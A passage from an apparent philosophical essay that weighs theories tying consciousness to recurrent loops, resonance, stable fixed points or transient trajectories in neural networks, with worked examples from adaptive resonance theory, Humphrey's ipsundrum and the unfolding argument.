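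The proposal would add the activity itself as another candidate for what is represented. Memory drift doesn't establish this, because the activity can guide behavior while representing the cue inaccurately. Monkeys' reports of a location become less accurate as the delay gets longer, and *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* links this to models in which noise slowly moves the persistent activity. Suppose a cue appears at 90 degrees on a circle and the activity drifts until it corresponds to 97. The monkey looks at 97, so its behavior follows the present activity rather than the cue. The activity can still represent the cue's location, just as a faulty map still represents the mountains when a hiker follows it. We call the monkey's response an error because the activity was supposed to preserve the cue's location.

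The activity helps cause its own continuation, but this does not make it about itself, just as a copy of a map of Paris is about Paris rather than the original map.

O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026), in *Smooth embeddings in contracting recurrent networks driven by regular dynamics*, consider contracting networks, in which differences between starting states shrink over time. The state of such a network comes to depend on a window of recent inputs, and they conclude that it represents a trajectory through time rather than a snapshot. The bistable unit is not contracting because it has two stable rates, which let it hold a trace of an input indefinitely. In both cases the state carries information about past input to the network.

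### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme ties consciousness to feedback. When an image reaches the eye, signals sweep forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second, and neurons in the highest of these areas can already distinguish faces from houses. Lamme holds that this forward sweep is unconscious, and that conscious seeing begins when higher areas send signals back and start an exchange with lower ones. On this view, an exchange among visual areas is enough for experience, even if the information never reaches the frontal areas a person needs to report it.

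Part of the evidence comes from monkeys viewing a textured figure on a textured background. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond first to the lines in their own small patch of the image. A little later they fire more strongly if the patch belongs to the figure, which they could hardly do without feedback from neurons that respond to larger areas of the scene. Lamme and colleagues found that anesthesia removes this later enhancement but leaves the early response largely intact. Masking the image with a second one has a similar effect. Critics can reply that feedback may be needed to work out what is in the scene, rather than to make the result conscious.

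Even if Lamme is right, his theory offers little support for the fixed-point proposal. It requires feedback but doesn't require the activity to settle. It also explains why a perception is conscious by how the brain processes it, not by what the perception is about. The neurons exchange signals about the figure, but nothing in the theory implies that they also represent this exchange.

A same-order theorist could still use the feedback. Kriegel needs a real psychological process to bind the two parts of a conscious state into one, and recurrent processing is a reasonable candidate. But one part would still have to represent the other. A feedback signal that predicted a lower area's activity, and could do so incorrectly, would come closer to representing that activity than one that merely strengthened it.

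### The ipsundrum

In the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory, the loop does need to sustain itself. Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, summarizes the theory as an evolutionary story. Simple animals respond to stimulation with reflexes, such as pulling away. Once a central ganglion controls the reflex, the animal can monitor its response by keeping a copy of the command it sends to its muscles. Later the outward response stops being useful, and the command goes to an internal map of the body instead. Sensation and internal command now feed each other, and the loop can stabilize into a repeating attractor. Humphrey calls this the ipsundrum and thinks it gives sensations their felt quality.

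Sanyal built a small software agent around such a loop. Leaving out some details, its core is

N_t = F(I_t + πE_{t−1} + b)

X_t = dX_{t−1} + (1 − d)N_t

E_t = ghX_t

I is evidence of harm or benefit from the agent's simulated senses, N is how salient the sensation is, X is a running average of N, and E is the signal that the loop feeds back. The other letters are constants or slowly varying settings. If F returns its input unchanged and the values stay within the program's limits, these equations combine into X_t = αX_{t−1} + (1 − d)(I_t + b), where α = d + (1 − d)ghπ. At each step, a fraction α of any disturbance remains. With d = 0.9 and no feedback, a disturbance halves in about 7 steps. If the feedback term ghπ is 0.8, α rises to 0.98 and halving takes about 34 steps. While α is below 1, the loop has only one resting level, so it prolongs a sensation without giving it a second stable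 state like the "on" rate of the bistable unit.

Sanyal compared three versions. All of them monitor a copy of their own motor command. The first has no loop, the second adds the loop, and the third also adds "affect", a simulated bodily budget with readings for how good and how aroused the agent's condition is. None of them learns. The table gives the average results, most of them over 20 runs with different random seeds:

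| | No loop | Loop | Loop and affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory trace after a harmful contact (area above baseline) | about 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Steps of planned caution after the contact | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Reduction in sensory activity when the loop is disabled | about 0 | 20.3% | 27.9% |
| Hazards touched in a grid world | 14.3 | 2.45 | 0.26 |
| Success in reaching the goal there | 50% | 72% | 99% |

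For the first two rows, Sanyal forced the agent to touch a hazard once, removed the hazard, and recorded which actions it planned over the next 200 steps. Both versions with a loop kept a trace of the contact, but only the one with affect continued to plan cautious actions, turning to look around instead of moving ahead. It also scanned its surroundings far more often during free exploration, about 31 times per run compared with about once.

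Humphrey expects conscious creatures to seek out sensations for their own sake, so Sanyal also let the agents choose between a scenic and a dull route to the same goal. The first two versions chose the scenic route 7 percentage points less often when it was familiar, and the third only 1 point less often. However, the 95% interval for the 7-point drop runs from −2 to 16, so there may be no real difference. Sanyal adds that the third version's preference follows from its design, since scenery directly improves its readings.

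Sanyal does not claim that any of the agents is conscious, and grants that the result of disabling the loop is partly circular, because the loop was included to produce persistence. The contrast between the second and third versions is more informative. Both have a lasting sensory trace, but the trace leads to lasting caution only when the rest of the system uses it in the right way.

The copy of the motor command is a fair candidate for self-representation, in the sense of one part of the agent representing another. The copy is smoothed, so it lags behind the command and can be inaccurate. In the versions with a loop, the agent uses it to decide whether to keep processing a percept. But the version without a loop also has the copy, so the copy doesn't depend on the loop.

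The planner is another candidate for self-representation. Before an agent with the loop acts, its planner runs the loop's equations forward to predict the agent's internal values after each possible action, and the agent prefers actions that lead to better values. These predictions are about the agent's own states, can be wrong, and guide what it does. But they are about future states rather than the present one, and the planner can make them whether or not the loop has settled.

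## Adaptive resonance theory and conscious states

Adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976 and developed with Gail Carpenter and others, describes a loop between two levels of a network. The loop sustains itself only if the signals going up match the signals coming down well enough. Grossberg holds that every conscious state is a self-sustaining state of this sort. In Lamme's and Humphrey's theories, activity also travels around a loop, but no such match is required.

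### Learning without forgetting

ART began as a theory of memory. People can describe many scenes from a film they have seen once, and they learn new faces without forgetting their families' faces. Many artificial networks can't do both. If their connections change fast enough to learn from one example, the changes overwrite what those connections stored before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, calls the need to learn quickly while keeping old memories the stability–plasticity dilemma. Hopfield networks have a version of this problem, losing nearly all their stored patterns when they store too many. To solve it, ART changes an existing memory only when a new input resembles it closely enough, and otherwise starts a new one.

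An ART network has a level of feature detectors and a level of category cells, with adjustable connections in both directions. An input activates some of the feature detectors, which send signals up to the category cells. The category cells compete, and the one that receives the strongest signal wins. It then sends back a learned pattern of features, called an expectation. Features that appear in both the input and the expectation stay active, while inhibition silences the others. A separate orienting system measures how much of the input remains active.

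If enough features survive, they and the category keep exciting each other. This mutual excitation, called resonance, lasts long enough for the connections, which change more slowly than the activity, to learn. If too few survive, the orienting system sends a burst of arousal to all the category cells alike. The category that failed then loses the renewed competition because its signals have weakened with recent use, and another category wins. The search continues until a category matches well enough or the network recruits a cell that has not learned anything yet.

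The test for a good enough match is

|I ∧ w| / |I| ≥ ρ

where I is the input, w is the expectation, I ∧ w contains the features present in both, and the vertical bars count features. The number ρ, called vigilance, is the smallest share of the input that has to match. Suppose the input is (1,1,1,0,0) and the winning category expects (1,1,0,0,1). They share the first two features, so I ∧ w is (1,1,0,0,0), and the match is 2/3. At a vigilance of 0.6 the network resonates, and at 0.8 it resets. Grossberg (2017), in *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory*, describes how neurons could carry out this test without dividing anything. The input excites the orienting system with strength ρ|I|, and the surviving features inhibit it. With ρ = 0.6 the excitation is 1.8 and the inhibition is 2, so the orienting system stays quiet. With ρ = 0.8 the excitation is 2.4, and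 it fires.

In the simplest version of ART, a category that resonates keeps only the expected features that the input also had. A new category cell starts out expecting every feature, so any input matches it perfectly, and it then learns exactly that input. If no other trained category matches, the example ends like this:

| | Vigilance 0.6 | Vigilance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the test | Resonance | Reset, then resonance with a new category |
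| Old category's expectation afterward | (1,1,0,0,0) | (1,1,0,0,1) |
| New category's expectation afterward | None needed | (1,1,1,0,0) |

At a vigilance of 0.8, the network has learned the new pattern after one exposure and the old memory is intact. At 0.6, the old memory has become more general, but its original pattern, (1,1,0,0,1), still matches it at 2/3, which exceeds the threshold. Since learning can only remove features from an expectation, a category with five features can change at most four times before it is permanently stable. Carpenter and Grossberg proved in 1987 that learning in an ART network is stable for any inputs in any order.

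Vigilance therefore controls how general the categories are. A network with low vigilance can learn that everyone has a face, while one with high vigilance can learn the front view of one friend's face. Vigilance can also rise after a mistake. If the network in the example resonates at a vigilance of 0.6 and classifies a fox as a dog, the error raises vigilance to just above 2/3, the smallest increase that triggers a reset. Grossberg calls this match tracking.

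### Resonant states and conscious states

*The resonant brain* (Grossberg, 2019) adds that resonance amplifies and synchronizes the firing of the neurons involved. ART predicts that all conscious states are resonant but not the converse, and Grossberg gives examples of resonances that never become conscious. One, between the parietal and prefrontal cortex, helps to open gates in the basal ganglia that release thoughts and actions suited to the situation. Another, between the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus, stabilizes what an animal has learned about where it is.

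Grossberg's explanation is that these resonances include no feature detectors driven by external senses, such as vision and hearing, or by internal senses, such as those that support emotion. This restriction is reasonable and fits the common view that experience is mostly sensory and emotional.

Some brain processes do not resonate. To reach for a cup, the brain has to compare where the hand is with where it should go. If the cup is 30 centimeters away and the hand has moved 10 centimeters, the difference is 20 centimeters, and it shrinks to 0 as the hand arrives. A perfect match therefore ends the activity instead of producing mutual excitation. Grossberg concludes that such motor representations are unconscious, and that this is why people can consciously remember facts but not the procedures by which they move. This case is awkward for the fixed-point proposal. Once the hand has arrived,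 the difference stays at 0 and correctly indicates that two parts of the system agree, but according to ART this settled state is not conscious.

A resonance need not be a fixed point. The one in the five-feature example is, because with a steady input each round of signals leaves the same two features and the same category active. But Grossberg expects resonant activity in the brain to oscillate. In 1976 he predicted "order-preserving limit cycles", in which the cells' activities rise and fall together but the more active features stay ahead of the less active ones. Only the ranking of the features stays the same, and it can't do so indefinitely, because the signals weaken with use and the resonance ends.

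### Seeing, knowing and the evidence

Grossberg assigns different resonances to different kinds of experience. Conscious seeing depends on a surface–shroud resonance between a representation of the object's surface in visual area V4 and a shroud, which is a pattern of spatial attention in the parietal cortex that fits the object's shape. Recognizing the object depends on a feature–category resonance between V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, like the one in the example. When someone sees a familiar object and knows what it is, the two resonances synchronize.

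The theory also offers a reason why seeing should be conscious. The retinal image has a hole at the blind spot, and veins block other parts. The visual system fills in these gaps over several stages, and a reach based on an early stage might go to the wrong place. Grossberg proposes that the surface–shroud resonance marks the stage at which the representation is complete enough to act on. This explains why the brain would need to mark that stage, but it is less clear why the mark should feel like anything.

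Some of the evidence concerns ART's matching process, in which an expectation can prime feature cells but normally can't make them fire by itself. In 1994 Sillito and colleagues found that feedback from the visual cortex to the thalamus affects only cells that the eye is already driving, and synchronizes those that fit the pattern the cortex is responding to. A later version of the model, with spiking neurons, predicted fast gamma rhythms during a match and slower beta rhythms during a mismatch. Grossberg (2020), in *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing*, cites support for this prediction from recordings in V1, V4 and the hippocampus.

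These findings support ART's account of matching more than its account of consciousness. The hippocampus takes part in one of the resonances that Grossberg considers unconscious, so a gamma rhythm there presumably doesn't indicate an experience.

The case for linking resonance to consciousness rests mainly on simulations. Grossberg and colleagues have built models whose resonances change with the stimulus much as people's reports do. They explain, for example, binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer is conscious of one at a time. Related models cover many other effects, including masking and change blindness, and this breadth counts in ART's favor. A good fit to any single effect proves little, though, since another researcher has modeled rivalry with a network of six neurons, which hardly anyone would call conscious.

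### What a resonance represents

The features in a resonance represent properties of the thing in view, and the category represents what kind of thing it is. The resonance marks that the two agree, and Grossberg describes it as an indicator that the network is processing something worth learning. Learning is a consumer of this indicator, since the connections between the two levels change quickly only during resonance. The indicator can be wrong. If a fox matches the dog category well enough, the network resonates and adjusts that category to fit the fox. A later failed prediction can expose the mistake. So a resonance much more plausibly has content than the settled value 0.9575 does. The content would be something like "this category fits this input".

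That content doesn't come from the activity returning to itself. If someone disconnected the orienting system in the example network at a vigilance of 0.8, the two shared features and the old category would keep supporting each other just as they do at 0.6. With no vigilance, even the slightest overlap would be enough. Poor and good matches can both satisfy x = f(x), so the network needs a further process to tell them apart.

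The version of same-order theory in which one part of a conscious state represents another seems to fit ART better. The active features could be the part that represents the world, and the expectation could be the part that represents the features. Resonance would integrate the two parts. It is the kind of real process Kriegel asks for, because the resonant state ends when the exchange between the levels breaks down. The expectation can also misrepresent the features. In the example, it included the fifth feature, which was absent, and left out the third, which was present.

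However, the expectation may not be about the feature detectors' activity. A dog category seems to be about dogs, and its expectation about how dogs look, while the feature detectors respond to how this animal looks. When the two agree, they may be like two witnesses who describe the same car. Their statements can be compared and can support each other without either being about the other. It is simpler to say that both levels represent the animal, so we would need a reason to say instead that the expectation represents the feature detectors' activity.

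The network keeps information about agreement in the orienting system, separate from the features themselves. Inhibition has silenced both features on which the input and the expectation differed, so the surviving pattern, (1,1,0,0,0), shows no sign of a disagreement. The orienting system registers how good the match was, but not what matched. Grossberg makes this a general principle. The attentional system, which contains the features and categories, has information about how it has classified an input but not about whether the classification is correct, while the orienting system has information about whether the classification is correct but not about what it is. This looks more like the two-state theory, in which a separate and unconscious state monitors the first, but it isn't a good example of that either, since the orienting system's signal would be the same for a well-matched dog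 and a well-matched teapot. A same-order theorist could count the orienting system as part of the conscious state, but would have to explain how a signal that doesn't distinguish dogs from teapots helps to make someone aware of seeing a dog.

ART and Kriegel's theory also differ on what makes a state conscious. According to a summary by Closer To Truth, Kriegel thinks the representation of the world determines which experience someone has, while the higher-order representation and the integration of the two determine whether there is an experience at all. Grossberg thinks the representation of the world partly determines whether there is an experience, because a resonance without sensory or emotional features stays unconscious. If agreement between levels were enough for self-representation, the hippocampal resonance would represent itself without being conscious. Kriegel could reply that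 it doesn't represent itself suitably, but Grossberg excludes it because it lacks sensory or emotional features, not because of how it represents itself.

### The unfolding argument

Other critics doubt that loops matter to consciousness at all. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, start from the fact that a feedforward network, in which signals only travel forward, can reproduce the input–output behavior of any recurrent network over a finite time. It does this by using copies of the recurrent network's units in place of repeated updates. For example, a recurrent unit with f(x) = tanh(2x) goes from 0.1 to 0.9569 in seven updates. A chain of seven units, each applying tanh(2x) to the previous unit's value, also turns 0.1 into 0.9569, without a loop.

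Scientists test theories of consciousness by what people report or do, so these tests can't distinguish two systems that always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Measuring internal activity doesn't help, because the theories are supposed to explain how that activity relates to consciousness. If one system is recurrent, the other is feedforward, and a theory says that only the recurrent one is conscious, then the theory is false if the feedforward one is conscious too. If the theory's defenders insist that it isn't, no experiment could support them, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science. They imagine a patient whose surgeon has replaced the brain's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant, and who still talks about hearing the rain exactly as before.

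Their targets are Lamme's theory and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Supporters of integrated information theory accept the premise about behavior. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* constructs a recurrent and a feedforward network that behave identically for at least four time steps, and counts only the recurrent one as conscious. A later statement of the theory, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, adds that a system at a fixed point "does" nothing but may still have an experience. On this view the experience would come from the causal connections among the parts, not from the fixed point.

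There are several ways to resist the unfolding argument. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that an unfolded network tends to behave differently from the original when someone interferes with it, and that unfolding a whole brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources. Doerig and colleagues need only a possible network, so the resources required don't affect their logic, but the response to interference is a real difference between the two systems. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that the targeted theories may be compatible with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, if "what it does" includes the finer details of how it works. Others have appealed to first-person experience as evidence, but Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reject that appeal in *First-person experience cannot rescue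 causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*.

Defenders of the fixed-point proposal face a different choice, because unfolding a network removes the loop but not the fixed point. If someone holds the input to the seven-unit chain at 0.1, the units settle one after another at 0.1974, 0.3754 and so on up to 0.9569, and then nothing changes. The state of the whole chain now satisfies x = f(x), although no unit affects itself even indirectly. Defenders must either say that the fixed point is what matters, and accept that any feedforward network with a steady input ends up in a self-representing state, or say that the loop matters and answer the unfolding argument.

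### Grossberg's reply

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, apply the unfolding argument and three other tests to 13 theories. They give ART credit for addressing cases like masking, in which people are conscious of a stimulus under some conditions and not under others. They say that whether the unfolding argument applies to ART depends on how one interprets the theory. It applies, as it does to Lamme's theory, if resonance requires actual feedback, but not if resonance is a function that many kinds of network could perform. Their main objection is that fewer than 100 neurons could implement a resonance, even one with several levels, and they ask how conscious resonances differ from unconscious ones.

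Grossberg replies that ART's circuits combine consciousness, learning, expectation, attention, resonance and synchrony, and that nobody can unfold such circuits into a feedforward network. He grants that different physical systems can perform the same simple function, but denies that they can perform the same combination of functions when that combination is rich enough. He adds that ART follows uniquely from a thought experiment about how a system can correct its errors when no single cell can detect them.

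The first part of this reply seems too strong as a claim about behavior over a limited time. Resonance, expectation and synchrony are patterns of activity, and a long enough chain could reproduce their effects on the output. Even if ART is the only design that solves error correction under Grossberg's assumptions, a system that copies its outputs doesn't have to meet those assumptions.

Learning offers ART a more promising defense against the unfolding argument, because an ART network changes its own connections as it runs, while an ordinary feedforward network has fixed ones. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) reports recent proofs that recurrent networks with changeable connections are protected from the specifics of the argument. It notes that the proofs don't settle whether recurrence or learning provides the protection, and proposes basing a theory of consciousness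 on continual learning instead of feedback. If that is right, ART may be easier to defend than Lamme's theory, because ART ties resonance to learning. This doesn't help the fixed-point proposal, because while a resonance is changing the network's connections, the activity may be steady, but the activity and the connections together are not at a fixed point.

Grossberg says only that classifying networks as small or large is unhelpful, because what matters is a series of processing stages in a particular order. But Doerig and colleagues' estimate of 100 neurons already allowed for several stages. The five-feature network needs fewer than ten cells, and connecting its inputs to five light sensors would give it feature detectors driven by an external sense, which the unconscious resonances lack. ART doesn't imply that this device would be conscious, but Grossberg would have to say what else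 it lacks. As with the pendulum and the thermostat, that further condition might explain more about consciousness than the resonance does.

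## Stable states or transient trajectories as the basis of experience

Grossberg ties consciousness to resonance, which may oscillate and soon dies out. Other theorists have identified an experience with the stable pattern a network settles into, which is much closer to the claim that experiences are fixed points. A rival group thinks an experience is a path through a series of states, most of which the brain passes through without stopping.

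### Experiences as stable patterns

In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues published the standard statement of parallel distributed processing, an approach that models thinking with networks of simple units. They suggested that relatively stable states dominate the contents of consciousness, so that a stream of thought is a sequence of such states. They didn't require complete stability. On their account, consciousness reflects the average activity of a large set of units over a few hundred milliseconds, and if the network settles slowly, the average covers a changing series of patterns. If a network never settles, averaging can hide its activity. The sign-reversed unit, which alternates between 0.9575 and −0.9575, averages 0, the same as an inactive unit.

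Donald Mathis and Michael Mozer built working models of this idea in the mid-1990s. Each module in their models first maps its input to a rough answer, which an attractor network then cleans up by settling into a stable state. They proposed that people are conscious of whatever these modules hold in a persistent state, but set aside the question of why this feels like anything. In their simulations, settling from time to time improved performance because it removed noise and forced decisions before errors could build up. These benefits would be just as useful to a brain that had no experiences.

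O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, propose that each experience is a stable pattern of activity in a network of neurons, and that every such pattern is an experience. They call this a vehicle theory because it explains consciousness by what a representation is, whereas process theories explain it by what the brain does with a representation.

O'Brien and Opie require stability because they think only stable patterns of activity make information explicit, meaning that a distinct physical object carries each item of information. A network's connections don't do this, since the same connections store everything the network has learned. In their view, a network's activity changes too fast while it is settling to form a determinate pattern that could be interpreted. Once the network has settled, its activity pattern is a single object with a single content.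 Other networks can then use this pattern as input, because a network can finish settling only if its input stays steady.

This gives O'Brien and Opie a simple division between conscious and unconscious. Unconscious processing is the network's settling, which the connections guide without making anything explicit, and experience is the stable state that results. They think the same division could not apply to a conventional computer program, because it manipulates explicit symbols at every step, and most of these steps would have to be unconscious.

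O'Brien and Opie's theory also implies that the brain has many experiences at once. At any moment, hundreds or thousands of its networks may have settled into stable patterns, and the person's experience is the sum of these patterns. O'Brien and Opie support this with cases in which brain damage removes one element of experience and leaves the rest. One woman lost the ability to see motion, so tea looked frozen as she poured it, but she could still see colors and shapes and could hear or feel that something was moving.

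If O'Brien and Opie are right, fixed points matter to experience whether or not they represent themselves. The content of a stable pattern is the color, sound or bodily condition it represents, and it need not include anything about the pattern itself. A same-order theorist who adopted their view would still have to add self-representation.

In *Acausality and the Machian Mind*, Jameson (2014) proposes that conscious moments correspond to fixed points of a Hopfield-like network, which are states where x = R(x) and R is the update map. For example, people can see the Necker cube, a line drawing, as a cube in either of two orientations, and each way of seeing it is a fixed point. Jameson suggests that knowing something is sensing a stable fixed point. Small disturbances push the network toward alternatives, it returns, and the contrast reveals what the state means.

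This idea is attractive, but it depends heavily on the disturbances, because a network exactly at its fixed point would not produce any alternatives. The contrast is also between two orientations of a cube, so it seems to reveal something about the cube. Jameson also argues that conscious moments should resemble memories because all our familiar memories come from conscious moments. That would help to explain why a brain can store its experiences, but an event can be recorded without resembling its record, as when a photograph records a party.

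### How stable, and for how long?

O'Brien and Opie's article appeared with commentaries, many of which attacked the stability requirement. Mangan, in *What's new here?*, points out that networks usually provide the most information after they have settled completely. If settled networks are always conscious, unconscious networks must lack this advantage, and Mangan sees no evidence that they do. O'Brien and Opie's account of settling explains how unconscious processing could work without stable patterns, but not why unconscious networks would never reach them.

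Early vision is a likely place to find networks that settle into stable states without producing experience. Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, appeals to David Marr's influential theory of vision, in which the brain first represents light intensities and abrupt changes in them. People don't seem to be aware of these representations. Van Gulick similarly argues, in the commentaries on O'Brien and Opie, that a neural network can easily be put into a stable pattern, and that no plausible theory should count the pattern as an experience if it is about a patch of light on the retina.

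Velmans argues that people sometimes process the meaning of words they don't consciously hear. In an experiment by John Groeger, people heard the sentence "She looked ___ in her new coat" in one ear and chose "smug" or "cosy" to complete it, while the word "snug" played in the other ear. If "snug" was just loud enough to detect, people tended to choose "smug", which resembles it in form. If it was quieter, they tended to choose "cosy", which resembles it in meaning.

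O'Brien and Opie had already replied to older experiments of this kind. They suggested that listeners may have briefly attended to the second ear and then forgotten what they heard, and they noted that the effects disappeared in several studies that controlled attention better. This reply is harder to apply to Groeger's result, because a brief awareness of "snug" should have pushed people toward "smug". O'Brien and Opie could say instead that the quiet word affected how other networks settled without producing a stable pattern of its own. But they hold that unstable activity can't carry meaningful messages between networks, so they would have to explain how the word's meaning affected those other networks.

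Schröder raises a similar difficulty using the example of driving. People often hit the brakes before they consciously see a car coming from the right. If the visual network has to settle before it can guide the foot, and settling produces the experience, the driver should consciously see the car before braking.

Whether information is explicit may also depend on more than the pattern that carries it. An encrypted letter is a distinct physical object, but its information is hardly explicit to someone without the key. Schröder concludes that explicitness depends partly on how easily a system can use the information. If so, the vehicle theory has to take processes into account after all, much as accounts of representation had to include the consumer.

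The most practical objection is that O'Brien and Opie do not say how long a pattern must last. They call a pattern stable when its neurons fire simultaneously at a constant rate, and note that real networks can reach many stable states per second. Schröder replies that any pattern is stable over a short enough interval. Engineers can test an artificial network for stability by holding its input constant and waiting for the output to stop changing, but a brain's input is never constant, so a change in its output may only reflect a change in its input.

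Whether the one-unit network counts as stable depends on the threshold we choose. If we call it stable whenever its residual is below 0.1, a network that starts at 0.1 counts as stable immediately, then as unstable for three updates, and then as stable again. If the threshold is 0.01, it becomes stable only at the sixth update. Stability is harder to establish in neurons because they fire separate spikes. A neuron that fires 20 times a second produces about two spikes in a tenth of a second, which is too few to establish that its rate is constant. Researchers could average over many neurons, but then the average would be what is stable, rather than the precise pattern.

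Michael Thomas and Anthony Atkinson, in another commentary, ask what a pattern must be stable enough for. The theory is partly a process theory if the pattern must be stable enough for another process to use, and circular if it must be stable enough to be conscious. O'Brien and Opie could answer by finding a duration that separates seen from unseen stimuli in experiments, and treating it as a discovery. That would avoid the circularity but would not explain why that duration mattered.

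George Reeke, also writing in the commentaries, argues that stability is incompatible with the flow of experience and that a stable signal carries no information. Neither argument seems decisive. A steady red light gives drivers information as long as it could have been green. O'Brien and Opie suggest that a rapid series of stable patterns could feel continuous. A representation of movement also doesn't have to move. The woman who saw frozen tea had presumably lost a part of the brain that represents motion, and that part could have used a steady pattern to do so, much as a speedometer needle holds still while the car travels at a constant 60.

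### How activity can keep moving

Reeke recommended allowing that changing patterns can be conscious too. A theory based on this idea would need a way to distinguish orderly changes of state from noise. Researchers have described several ways a network can linger near one state after another without settling in any of them.

The one-unit network can linger near where a fixed point used to be. A steady inhibitory input that changes its map to f(x) = tanh(2x − 0.54) is just strong enough to remove the upper fixed point. A unit that starts at 0.9575 then takes 33 updates to drift from 0.80 to 0.57, with a residual as low as 0.0036, and drops below zero in another six. An observer who saw only a few updates in the middle of this drift would think the unit had settled.

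Ichiro Tsuda, who applies chaos theory to the brain, has proposed that brain activity wanders among the remains of many such attractors, a process he calls chaotic itinerancy. Roughly, a group of neurons approaches a former attractor because most nearby paths still lead toward it, and for a while the group's activity is simple and orderly. Eventually the activity drifts out through one of the former attractor's exits and moves chaotically through a much larger set of states until it comes close to another former attractor. Chaotic motion follows a deterministic rule, but tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change what happens, so which former attractor the activity reaches next depends on small differences in how it left the last one. The one-unit example has only the slow passage, since the unit ends up at its remaining fixed point near −0.99 and stays there.

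Mikhail Rabinovich and colleagues described a more predictable route, along a chain of saddle points. The directions that lead out of one saddle bring the activity to the next. A standard example has three groups of neurons, with activities that follow

dx_i/dt = x_i(1 − Σ ρ_ij x_j)

where ρ_ij is how strongly group j inhibits group i. Let each group inhibit itself with strength 1, the next group with strength 0.5 and the previous group with strength 2. Group 3 is followed by group 1. When group 1 is active at 1 and the others are nearly silent, group 2 grows at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while group 3 shrinks at a rate of 1. Group 2 eventually takes over and suppresses group 1. Group 3 can now grow, and the same thing happens again, so the groups take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 1.

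The states (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are exact fixed points of these equations, but the activity only passes near them. It stays near each one longer if the next group's activity was smaller when the current group took over. Group 2 takes about 12 units of time to reach 0.5 if it starts at 0.001, and about 26 if it starts at 0.000001. Because activity shrinks faster than it grows at each saddle, nearby paths converge on the same route. A chain of this kind can therefore follow a reliable sequence even though every fixed point along it is unstable.

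Smell provides some of the best evidence that brains use such sequences. Ofer Mazor and Gilles Laurent reported in 2005 that neurons in the locust's first smell center reached a steady pattern if an odor lasted long enough. But the patterns for different odors were easiest to tell apart earlier, while the activity was still changing, and neurons at the next stage responded mostly during that period. This is a direct problem for O'Brien and Opie's claim that networks can communicate usefully only through stable patterns.

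Metastability is a more general term for partial and temporary coordination. Scott Kelso's work on it began with rhythmic finger movements. Suppose two rhythms have different natural speeds but each pulls the other toward its own timing, so that the gap φ between them follows dφ/dt = Δ − sin φ, where Δ is the difference in speed. If Δ is 0.9, the gap settles at about 64 degrees and the rhythms lock together. If Δ is 1.05, the pull is slightly too weak to lock them, and there is no fixed point. The gap keeps growing, but even without chaos or noise it slows down near 90 degrees, so it spends about 90% of the time between 0 and 180 degrees, the half of the cycle where the rhythms nearly lock.

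### Experience as a trajectory

Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, hold that an experience is a system's trajectory through its macrostates during some interval. A macrostate is a group of detailed states treated as one at a coarser level, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. They require the boundaries between macrostates to come from the system's own dynamics, because whether something has an experience can't depend on how an observer describes it. They suggest that metastable activity creates such boundaries in a waking brain, because coordinated patterns persist for a while and then change abruptly.

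On this view, the structure of experience matches the structure of the macrostates and the transitions between them. The richness of an experience depends on how complex the trajectory is, and a system's capacity for experience depends on all the trajectories it could follow. If every trajectory were possible, nothing in the dynamics would distinguish one region of the state space from another, and the system would have no experience. Prolonged synchrony, in which all the neurons fire together, would also limit the range of representations.

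The theory has an advantage in explaining why experience seems to take time. Moyal and colleagues cite William James, who described the present as having "a certain breadth of its own" rather than being an instant. Hearing the third note of a tune is different from hearing the same note alone, and a trajectory includes the earlier notes. But a stable pattern could also include a trace of them, so the example doesn't refute O'Brien and Opie.

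The two theories are also closer than they first appear, because a brain can remain in one macrostate while its detailed state keeps changing. Proponents of both could agree that a macrostate lasts for a few hundred milliseconds, but they would disagree about whether the experience consists in that macrostate or in the passage from one macrostate to the next.

O'Brien and Opie agree with Moyal and colleagues that ordinary digital computers don't have experiences, but for different reasons. O'Brien and Opie say that a simulated network contains a list of numbers describing a stable pattern, and that this list is no more a stable pattern than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. Moyal and colleagues say that people decide by convention what a computer's physical states stand for. If either argument is right, finding a solution to x = f(x) isn't enough for a program to produce the kind of state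 that matters for experience.

### Recordings of seen and unseen stimuli

Researchers often compare conscious with unconscious perception by showing people an image so faint that they see it only about half the time. Schurger, Sarigiannidis and Dehaene (2015) did this in *Cortical Activity is More Stable When Sensory Stimuli are Consciously Perceived* while recording the brain's magnetic and electrical activity. After an image appeared, the pattern across the magnetic sensors varied less from trial to trial, and it varied least when people said they saw the image. At about the same time, the pattern within a single trial was also more stable if the person had seen the image. Schurger and colleagues could classify individual trials as seen or unseen from stability alone, and differences in signal strength did not explain the result.

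Schurger and colleagues also applied the measure to electrical recordings from patients with disorders of consciousness listening to sounds. The results varied with the patients' diagnosed level of consciousness. They conclude that conscious perception may involve a "transient stabilization" of networks across the cortex. This supports O'Brien and Opie's emphasis on stability, but the finding concerns relative steadiness in a whole-brain signal and does not show that any network reached a fixed point.

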